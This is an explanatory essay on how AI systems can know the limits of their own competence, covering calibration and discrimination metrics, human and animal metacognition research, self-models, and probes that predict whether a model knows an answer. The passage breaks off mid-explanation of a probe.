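# How AI systems know the limits of their own competence, and how much of a self-model each kind of knowledge needs

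## What it means for an AI system to know its limits

An AI system knows its limits when it has information about what it can and cannot do reliably, and that information can change how it acts. For example, it might decline a task, look something up, ask for help, or warn the person who will rely on the result. We can call this competence self-knowledge. The more common term is metacognition, which psychologists use for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. However, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that AI researchers don't agree on what the term means. Some apply it to any step in which a model rereads and revises its output, others to a model's evaluation of its own competence from its internal states.

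### One agent, four limits

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, to fix a program it has never seen. The program loads shipping records, and some of them occasionally disappear. The agent could fail in several quite different ways.

An AI agent repairing a program that loses records may fail for several reasons. It may lack a fact, such as what a function in one of the program's libraries (ready-made code that many programs share) returns when a file is empty. It may also have every relevant fact and still be bad at this kind of work. For example, the records may vanish because of a concurrency bug, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other, and the agent may usually fail at those even though it handles most other repairs well. The records may also arrive in a file format unlike anything in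 the agent's training data (an "out of distribution" input), so that its past success with files is a poor guide to how it will do with this one. Finally, the repair may take 200 easy steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot undo a mistake, its chance of finishing without one is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

So the agent has four things to know: which facts it lacks, which skills it fails at, when an input is unlike its training data, and how likely it is to finish a long task. An agent could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might flag every unfamiliar library function but still take on concurrency bugs that it usually fails to fix.

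There is no reason to expect all four kinds of knowledge to require the same machinery. An internal uncertainty signal, some quantity inside the agent that rises and falls with its chance of being right, might be enough to send it to the library's documentation. Or the agent might need an explicit self-model, a stored description of its own abilities, which might also have to include the fact that it is an AI system.

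### What the agent consists of

At the core of the agent is a language model, a large neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could follow. One token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

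p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, as it turns an input into a prediction. Its weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations differ with every input, so they may contain some information about how well the model is handling the task. Anyone with access to the network can record them.

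An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. In the repair job, the commands are file edits, shell commands and test runs. Each turn of the loop is called a step.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three indicators of such a system's confidence, namely its token probabilities, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree. For example, a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse. Token probabilities can also mislead in a task like the repair. Many different patches (sets of changes to the code) would fix the fault, so a model could give each one a tiny probability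 while being almost certain to write one that works.

### Calibration and discrimination

If two agents each succeed on eight tasks in ten but only one warns of its failures, that one is more useful. Confidence can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. An agent is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its success rate and underconfident when its confidence falls below it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that a skewed confidence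 scale can be the best policy, for example when confident errors are especially harmful.

Discrimination, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It depends only on which tasks get higher confidence, not on the exact values.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to predict which tasks it will fail, and it can also have the second ability without the first. Suppose agents A and B each attempt ten tasks and succeed on eight. Agent A reports 80% confidence on every task, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which two tasks it will fail. Agent B reports 60% confidence on every task it passes and 30% on every task it fails. Its confidence separates the successes from the failures perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because the tasks at 60% always succeed and the tasks at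 30% never do.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 54% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.146 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bins, weighted by bin size. Agent B has eight tasks with a gap of 0.4 and two with a gap of 0.3, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.38. The result depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten of Agent B's tasks into one wide bin lowers the error to 0.26, the difference between a mean confidence of 54% and a success rate of 80%, although the agent hasn't changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the measure's faults. They add that a system can push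 its ECE towards zero by stating its overall success rate every time, as Agent A does.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of successes above the threshold against the share of failures above it. More simply, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as one half. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this interpretation for doctors rating medical images. Ten tasks with eight successes and two failures make sixteen such pairs. Agent A ties on all sixteen and scores 0.5, while Agent B ranks all sixteen correctly and scores 1.

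The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Brier (1950) devised it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasters, who had been tempted to shade their forecasts to suit the scoring system in use. His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2; the version now common for right-or-wrong outcomes is half that. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who can't tell wet days from dry ones does best by always stating the long-run frequency of rain, which is Agent A's policy.

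Why does Agent B come out slightly ahead on the Brier score, with calibration that bad? Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a decomposition that explains it:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance depends only on the success rate and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both agents. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, which is 0 for Agent A and 0.146 for Agent B. Resolution measures how much success rates at different confidence levels vary around the overall rate. Agent A uses only one confidence level, so its resolution is 0. Agent B's resolution is 0.16, the maximum for ten tasks with eight successes, and this slightly outweighs its poor calibration. Very different agents can therefore have similar Brier scores, so a claim that a system "knows its limits" needs calibration and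 discrimination reported separately.

Which of the two matters more depends on the decision. Agent A is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many of ten repairs to expect by Friday, because its figures correctly imply eight, while Agent B's imply between five and six. But a developer who can check only two repairs by hand should want Agent B, because its two lowest figures belong to the two that failed.

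Agent B's fault is also easier to fix than Agent A's. Guo and colleagues describe a method, histogram binning, that replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level in the past. With a short record of outcomes, this method would change Agent B's 60% to 100% and its 30% to 0%, which would correct it completely. The method can't help Agent A tell tasks apart, because Agent A gives every task the same confidence. To do that, Agent A needs information that varies from task to task. The correction also depends on future tasks resembling those in the record, and an unfamiliar program with a strange file format may not.

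Discrimination scores also depend on the tasks. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will seem to have more insight on an easy task than on a hard one, so comparing two agents on AUROC means little when their success rates are far apart. They also warn against relying on a single overall self-rating. If someone rates their memory highly and then does badly on a test, the mismatch could reflect a general reluctance to give low ratings or a real blindness to their own errors. The same is true of an agent that rates itself "good at debugging". Distinguishing the two explanations requires the confidence rating and result for each task.

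### Before and after the attempt

An estimate of success also depends on when the agent makes it. An agent forms in-advance confidence before it attempts a task and after-the-fact confidence once it has an answer or a finished piece of work. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, made the same distinction for human memory, between prospective judgments about future responses and retrospective judgments about a response already given.

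Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, adapt the distinction to coding agents. The quantity they want estimated is

P(agent succeeds on task t | I)

where I is the information available at the time. Before the attempt, I covers the description of the fault and the program's files, which the estimating agent may read but not change or run. (If it could try out solutions, it might fix on its own half-finished attempt instead of judging how hard the task is.) Afterwards, I includes the proposed patch. They also ask for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. An estimate at step 100 of 200 is a mixture, since it reviews the work done so far and forecasts the rest.

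In-advance confidence informs decisions about whether to start a task, how much time to allow, and whether to hand it to someone else. After-the-fact confidence informs the decision to submit the patch or send it for review. A reviewer can judge whether a finished patch works without knowing anything about the agent that wrote it. Before the patch exists, the estimate has to be based on the difficulty of the task and the ability of whoever will attempt it, so in-advance confidence is the more revealing test of whether an agent has information about itself.

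### Monitoring and control

An agent can assess itself well and still not act on that assessment. Nelson and Narens split a thinking system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which oversees it. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping its activity. Control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level. Nelson and Narens also assume that the meta level contains a model of the object level, but leave open how detailed that model has to be.

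Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Agent B would be an example if it assigned 30% confidence to a patch and then submitted it anyway. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes control without monitoring as a blanket policy that treats right and wrong outputs alike. A coding agent that asks the developer for approval before every edit would fit this description. Such an agent may look modest, but the developer can't learn from its requests where it is weak.

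Human memory offers a simple example of the two working together. People often have a quick feeling of knowing the answer to a question before they recall it, and Nelson and Narens suggest that this feeling determines whether they search their memory at all. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies this scheme to language models. The object level consists of attempts at a solution, and the meta level consists of self-assessments, including one made before the first attempt, and a learned rule for acting on them.

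The coding agent needs more than an accurate probability to act well on a self-assessment. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 40%. Several situations could produce that estimate, and they call for different responses. If the agent is missing a fact about the library, it should read the documentation. If the fault is a concurrency bug, documentation will probably not help, and the agent would do better to pass the job to a person or a specialised tool. If the file format is unfamiliar, it should try a few records first, and if the job takes 200 steps, it should set checkpoints from which it can recover. The developer's description of the fault may also be too vague to settle what counts as a repair. In that case the low estimate may not reflect a limit of the agent's, and the agent should ask the developer to clarify.

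## Internal signals and explicit self-models

The coding agent could have arrived at its 40% estimate in more than one way. Its activations may have formed a pattern that usually accompanies failed repairs, or it may have read a file of its past results with concurrency bugs. Either method could lead it to hand over the job, but the two require it to represent very different amounts of information about itself.

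### Five degrees of self-representation

An internal uncertainty signal that guides behaviour requires the least self-modelling. Suppose an agent's activations differ slightly between repairs that will work and repairs that will fail, and training has led it to run extra tests when the pattern for failure appears. Nothing in this mechanism represents the agent itself. Researchers often look for such signals with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. A probe may predict success using information that the agent doesn't use. To show that the signal guides behaviour, researchers also have to alter it and see the behaviour change.

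An agent may also be able to report the signal, for example by writing "I am 40% sure". The word "I" is weak evidence of this, because the agent may have written 40% only because it learned from its training text that everyone finds concurrency bugs hard. Better evidence would be a stated figure that changes when researchers alter the signal but not the wording of the task. In young children, a signal can guide behaviour even when they don't report it accurately. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes an experiment in which children aged three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, took a memory test, and rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly.

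A performance record, such as a table showing that model M repaired 17 of 20 file-handling faults and 3 of 20 concurrency bugs, exists whether or not a task is under way. An agent with this table can rank kinds of task by M's likely success before seeing an example of any of them, which it couldn't do with a signal that arises only during processing. If the agent relies on the table, its ranking should change when someone edits the entries. The record can describe any performer, and a human manager could use M's table to assign work.

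Recognising that the performer is oneself takes something more. To test for it, researchers could give an agent the records of M and of another model, N, whose strengths are the reverse of M's, and vary only whether the instructions identify the agent as M or as N. An agent that makes the connection should decline concurrency bugs in the first case and accept them in the second. (This would not show privileged access, which is information about itself that an outsider with the same records lacks.)

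Finally, an agent may describe itself as an AI system. This self-model could include its training cutoff, the date after which events are absent from its training data, or its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Whether it must also cover how the system was trained is a separate question. A human contractor and an AI agent with identical track records should draw different conclusions from them, even if each knows whose record it is. A contractor who fails to fix three concurrency bugs on Monday may have learned enough to do better on Tuesday, but an agent with fixed weights and no stored notes will not have. An agent gives evidence of this kind of self-model when it reaches conclusions that are right for an AI system but wrong for a person, and that it couldn't simply have copied from its instructions.

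A system does not need internal signals of its competence before it can have an explicit self-model. A language model could read a full description of itself in its instructions and still have no internal signal that distinguishes the tasks it does well from those it does badly.

### Knowing about M and knowing that one is M

If the agent is M, then "M is bad at concurrency bugs" and "I am bad at concurrency bugs" seem to describe the same fact. Why, then, count the agent's recognition that it is M as separate knowledge?

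In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to deal with the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry called the "I" in his belief essential because no substitute explains the action equally well.

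David Lewis gave a more abstract case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods know every proposition true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the gods have already narrowed the possibilities to a single world, so no further proposition could help them. Lewis concluded that each god fails to ascribe to himself a property such as living on the tallest mountain. Philosophers call such self-ascriptions self-locating beliefs, because they place the believer within a world.

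The coding agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it knows that M repairs 15% of concurrency bugs and N repairs 85%, and let q be the probability it assigns to being M. Its estimate of its own success is then

P(I succeed) = 0.15q + 0.85(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this is 50%, even though the agent knows both records perfectly. More test results for M and N would improve the estimate only if they helped the agent work out which model it was.

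### Feelings and beliefs in human metacognition

Psychologists made a similar distinction between signals and self-descriptions in people. In *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring* (1979), John Flavell separated metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experience. Metacognitive knowledge consists of stored beliefs about people as thinkers, about tasks and about strategies, such as a child's belief that she is better at arithmetic than at spelling. A metacognitive experience happens during thinking, such as the sudden feeling that one hasn't understood what someone just said.

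The child's belief is a small explicit self-model, and the feeling of not understanding works much like an internal uncertainty signal. But Flavell's metacognitive knowledge also covers other people and thinking in general, so not all of it is a self-model. What he calls metacognitive experiences are also conscious, while an internal uncertainty signal need not be.

Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008), in *Information-Based and Experience-Based Metacognitive Judgments*, apply a related distinction to single judgments. People make information-based judgments by reasoning from beliefs, such as "I am not very good in geography". Experience-based judgments start from cues in the thinking process, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. These cues have no content of their own, and they turn into a feeling without deliberate reasoning. They are by-products of other mental work, as when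 a student trying to learn a word notices how easy it is to learn, whereas reasoning about one's competence is a separate task done to assess it.

Someone who can't recall a name may infer from their expertise that they ought to know it, or may feel that it is on the tip of their tongue. *The Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 2000) points out that such feelings influence people who don't know where the feelings come from. This is the human counterpart of an agent that acts on a signal without having a description of itself.

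Beliefs can mislead when they are false. Koriat and colleagues cite research in which students overestimated their exam results, partly because they relied on inflated beliefs about their skills and paid less attention to how the exam had gone. Feelings can mislead when something that affects success does not affect the cues. Koriat and colleagues also review work in which people studying word pairs predicted that they would recall about 50% after a week but recalled less than 20%. They did not take the delay into account, presumably because a pair is just as easy to study whether the test is today or next week.

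Everybody knows that memories fade, so these people already had the belief they needed to correct their mistake. They applied it only when the experimenters drew attention to forgetting, for example by asking them how much they would forget. An AI agent could likewise have an accurate self-model and fail to consult it.

### Monkeys that decline tests and rats that wait

Researchers can study internal signals in animals with little risk that the subject is just repeating something it has heard about itself. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test always earned a food they liked less. On other trials, the monkeys had to take the test.

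Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they were forced to take. If they had declined tests at random, their accuracy would have been the same on both. They also declined more often as the delay grew and their memories faded. They chose before the test images appeared, so they can't have been reacting to how hard the test looked.

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to categorise mixtures of odours, which were hard to classify near the boundary between categories. In one version of the task, the reward came after a delay, and the rats were willing to wait longer when a model estimated that their confidence was higher. Many single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely matched the model's predictions.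 Later work from Kepecs's laboratory provided causal evidence by showing that inactivating this region disrupted the rats' waiting but not the accuracy of their choices.

The computation can be very simple. Let x be the share of odour A that a rat perceives in a mixture and b the boundary, here 50%. The rat chooses A whenever x is greater than b, and its confidence is the distance between them:

confidence = |x − b|

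Perception is noisy, so x varies even when the mixture stays the same. Suppose the mixture is 60% odour A and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The rat will choose correctly about 84% of the time. On average, x will be about 12.9 points from the boundary when the rat is right and 5.3 points when it is wrong, because a percept that lands on the wrong side rarely lands far across. A rat that waits longer when the distance is greater will therefore wait longer after correct choices than after errors, even with identical odours, although neither x nor b refers to the rat.

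This signal could still be specific to smells. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that a signal suited to metacognition should arise whatever the source of the information and should inform several kinds of behaviour. They found neurons in the same brain region that meet both conditions. This generality makes a signal more useful, but it doesn't add a representation of the animal itself.

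### Whether metacognition requires representing oneself

The philosopher Joëlle Proust counts these animals as metacognitive. She distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs about oneself and the task, from procedural metacognition, in which an agent monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without representing it as cognitive activity. She proposes that unconscious cues produce feelings through which the agent evaluates the activity. The content of a feeling is closer to "this is difficult" than to "I am bad at this", so an animal or infant could have it without any concept of a mind.

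Peter Carruthers, also a philosopher, thinks the animals' behaviour doesn't need metacognition. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, define metacognition as thinking about thinking, as human psychology usually does. One process can control another without being about it. Attention controls perception, for example, but isn't called metacognitive. They explain the animals' behaviour by first-order states, which represent the world and not the animal's own mind. A monkey in Hampton's experiment may find the test more attractive when it retains an image of what it saw, and the certain reward more attractive when the image has faded. Its choice would then depend on whether it has the memory, but it wouldn't have to represent whether it has it.

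Proust replies that rats facing the same odour show different confidence depending on whether they have chosen correctly. This is strong evidence against the theory that they have merely learned which odours are rewarded. It is much weaker evidence against Carruthers, because the distance |x − b| also differs between correct and mistaken choices. That distance is a fact about how the odour seems to the rat, so a first-order theorist can accept the whole model.

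*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) further challenges Carruthers's account of Hampton's monkeys. It tested six monkeys on a task that favoured working memory, which requires keeping an image actively in mind, and on another that favoured familiarity, which lets an animal recognise an image without having kept it in mind. The monkeys judged their memories accurately during the delay in both tasks. If a monkey can do this with no image in mind, it must be using something other than the presence or absence of that image. Carruthers could still appeal to another first-order trace, but he would have to say what it is and how it affects the choice.

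Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which Nicholson and colleagues gave adults an opt-out task like the ones used with monkeys and a second task in which they stated their confidence. If both tasks relied on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic participants matched the others on the opt-out task but did worse at stating their confidence, and people who were better at stating it also tended to be better at recognizing other people's mental states. Carruthers and Williams infer that people judge their own confidence partly with the abilities they use to understand others.

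The result is good evidence that guiding behaviour and reporting confidence can rely on different processes. It doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because Proust's theory also has two separate kinds of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge there could be two capacities, but see little reason to believe there are.

Carruthers also objects that if procedural monitoring counts as metacognition, then so does the control of ordinary movement. Proust answers that metacognition concerns activities with an informational goal, such as remembering, and that it works through conscious feelings that an agent can follow or ignore. This answer protects her definition but makes it harder to apply to AI, because whether a language model's signals count as metacognition then depends on whether the model is conscious.

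Nicholas Shea agrees that procedural metacognition requires no concepts of memory or belief and no self-ascription, but argues that it is more than first-order because the feeling involved is about a cognitive process. Hampton (2019) goes further than Proust and thinks that some of the monkeys' metacognition involves introspection of private mental states. Santiago Arango-Muñoz suggests that a signal and a self-description might connect because the same feeling of visual uncertainty can make someone look again or think about how well they see.

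Proust and Carruthers disagree about what the signal represents and whether it should be called metacognition, but they agree that an animal can act sensibly on its chance of being right without attributing anything to itself. The same should hold for an AI agent deciding whether to run one more test.

### Predictors trained on past outcomes

A critic could extend this conclusion from signals to nearly everything an agent might know about its limits. Suppose a developer collects 5,000 of M's past repairs and trains a small program to predict from a description of the fault whether M will succeed. The program gives a 15% chance of success for concurrency bugs and 85% for file-handling faults, and M uses these estimates to accept or decline work. M now behaves as though it knows its strengths and weaknesses. The predictor carries information about M, because its numbers would have been different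 if M had been a different model. But it has no entry for M. Its only input is the description of the fault, so it would give the same numbers if the developer replaced M with another model.

Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) describes how this is possible. He imagined people who never leave a place he calls Z-land or hear of anywhere else. When they see rain, they think "it's raining" and fetch umbrellas. Their thought concerns Z-land, but they need no idea of Z-land, because no other place ever matters to what they do. Similarly, a predictor that only ever serves M needs no representation of M. Its wiring links it to M, so the supermarket problem never arises.

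Proust draws on learning models in which an animal compares its present confidence with a running average of how its earlier confidence turned out, and adjusts. If this is how animals become calibrated, then accurate confidence on familiar tasks is no evidence of a self-model, and the same reasoning applies to AI systems. This is the strongest objection to any claim that knowing one's limits requires a self-model.

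Predicting success from past outcomes requires outcomes that bear on the current case, and sometimes there are none. Suppose M has succeeded at 90 of 100 jobs that involve downloading software, and its developer then cuts off its internet access. A predictor that reports M's average success rate will still give 90%. If M now fails every time, the average after n failures is 90/(100 + n), which doesn't fall below 50% until the 81st failure. Giving more weight to recent results would speed this up, but the predictor would still need failures to learn from. An agent that represents its lack of internet access can work out before the first attempt that the download will fail.

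Research on human learning offers some support for the reply. Koriat and colleagues describe two ways of correcting people who were overconfident about remembering certain word pairs. One used repeated study and testing to make them more sensitive to cues from their own experience. The other had them reason from a theory of why those pairs are deceptive. Both reduced overconfidence about the original pairs, but only the theory improved judgments about new ones. This shows an advantage of explicit beliefs over practice, but the theory was about memory and word pairs in general, so those beliefs need not have been about the learner.

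The reply also has limits, because some signals transfer to new situations without any theory. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) found that monkeys' awareness of their memories held up across several tests of generalisation. A signal can work on a new task without the agent ever having had feedback on it, as long as the signal keeps the same relation to success.

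A developer could also train one predictor on the outcomes of many systems and include facts about each system among its inputs, such as whether it has internet access. This predictor might give the right answer for M on the first attempt after the change, but it would rely on a description of M, which the original predictor lacked. M still needs no self-model if the developer supplies that description, but if M has to pick out the right description unaided, it needs to know which system it is.

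An experiment on whether an agent uses a self-model should therefore rule out the other explanations. The agent should have no past outcomes on the task and no helpful signal, and success should depend on a fact about the performer that has just changed. Researchers could tell the agent that it has lost internet access, or that another model has, and ask it to estimate its own chance of success before it tries anything. The estimate should fall in the first case and stay the same in the second.

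## Knowing which facts one lacks

An AI system knows that it lacks a fact when it can tell that it cannot retrieve the answer to a particular question. For example, a coding agent might need to know what a library function returns for an empty file. This limit is narrow, because an agent can be an excellent programmer and know the rest of the library well but still lack this one fact.

Researchers who study this limit first have to decide what counts as knowing an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked a model the same question many times and measured the share of correct answers. On this measure knowledge comes in degrees, so a model that answers correctly in 20 of 30 attempts scores 0.67. The measure overstates knowledge when guesses are likely to be right. For example, if asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100,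 a model that picks whole numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

### Obscure facts, invented names and missing values

The agent could lack an answer because the fact is obscure. The function exists and its documentation covers empty files, but the training data mentioned this once or never. In other cases there is no fact to find, for example when the developer misremembers a name and asks about a function that the library doesn't have. The developer might also paste in a settings file and ask for the timeout when that line is blank. Then the agent doesn't have to assess its memory at all. It only has to notice that the text doesn't contain the value. (Events after the training cutoff are missing for yet another reason, which a date can reveal.)

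The agent should look up the obscure function, tell the developer that it can't find the non-existent one, and ask for a complete copy of the settings file.

A model may not be able to distinguish an invented name from an obscure one. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 plausible but non-existent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen made them by recombining pieces of real ones and discarding any result that appeared in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.32 with those for common ones. This suggests that the models respond to unfamiliarity more than to non-existence.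 If so, when a model doesn't recognize a function, "I don't know this function" is a safer reply than "this function doesn't exist".

### Signals in the answers

The simplest signal of whether a model knows a fact is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that this probability was well calibrated in their largest models on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. It is harder to use when the model answers freely, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

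Later training can also distort these probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar distortion in their own models and largely corrected it by rescaling the probabilities.

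Disagreement among repeated answers is another sign that a model is guessing, even when nothing in any single answer indicates it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong.

Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, turns this disagreement into a number. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

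H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If the program samples ten answers and all ten agree, H is 0. If seven have one meaning and three have another, H is 0.88. If all ten differ in meaning, H is 3.32. The program compares meanings, so "Washington" and "George Washington" count as agreement.

A model's answers can agree and still be wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. Correct answers can also vary, as when a model is free to name any composite number.

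A model can make some use of disagreement among its own answers if it sees them. Kadavath and colleagues showed their models five of their answers to a question and asked whether a particular one was true. The models judged short answers better than when they saw only one, but benefited less on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. A model that answers only once doesn't have this evidence, so it would need something in its activations that predicts whether it is about to guess.

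### A trained estimate of whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues tried to train a language model to make such a prediction, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added a small extra output to the model, which estimated P(IK) after the model had read the question and before it wrote anything. For training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

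After training on trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia. On other kinds of task, its AUROC ranged from 0.928 on simple arithmetic to 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Its calibration often failed to transfer to these tasks, where it was mostly underconfident.

P(IK) also rose when the model gained access to an answer. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained the model only on questions without documents. An agent could use such an estimate to decide whether to consult documentation, and then to check whether the documentation helped.

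An estimate like this could reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in two models of the same size that had learned from different data, and looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was five to seven percentage points higher on the questions it alone got right, so the estimate contained a little information about the particular model.

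These results don't show that the original model already had a usable signal, because training P(IK) adjusted the whole network and may have created part of the ability being measured.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal already present in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They first asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

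Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity. For example, the feature for known names was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the feature for unknown names was active on the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers of the network.

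Ferrando and colleagues then tested how changing these features affected the models' behavior. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals became much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

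The boost was about twice the size of the activations it altered, so it shows only that the feature can cause refusals. The removal experiment is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on the feature. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some components of the network normally collect facts about an entity from the position of its name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to that position, so the model had less information about the entity to use.

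These features were already present before chat training, when the model had not yet learned to decline questions. Chat training seems to have linked refusal to this existing signal. The signal meets the standard of guiding behaviour without describing the model.

However, a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about what it refers to. The coding agent may have seen a function thousands of times and still not know what it does with an empty file. A signal that tracks only whether the name is familiar would then lead the agent to answer when it should look the function up, so it needs a signal about the whole question.

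### A probe that reads only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested for such a signal without changing the models. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, before it produced any part of an answer. They then let it answer and marked the result. The probe consists of the difference between two averages:

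w = (mean activation before correct answers) − (mean activation before incorrect answers)

For a new question with activation h, the score is the position of h along this direction:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two means and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with a mean of (3, 1) before correct answers and (1, 1) before incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A question with activation (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of correct answers. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both means.

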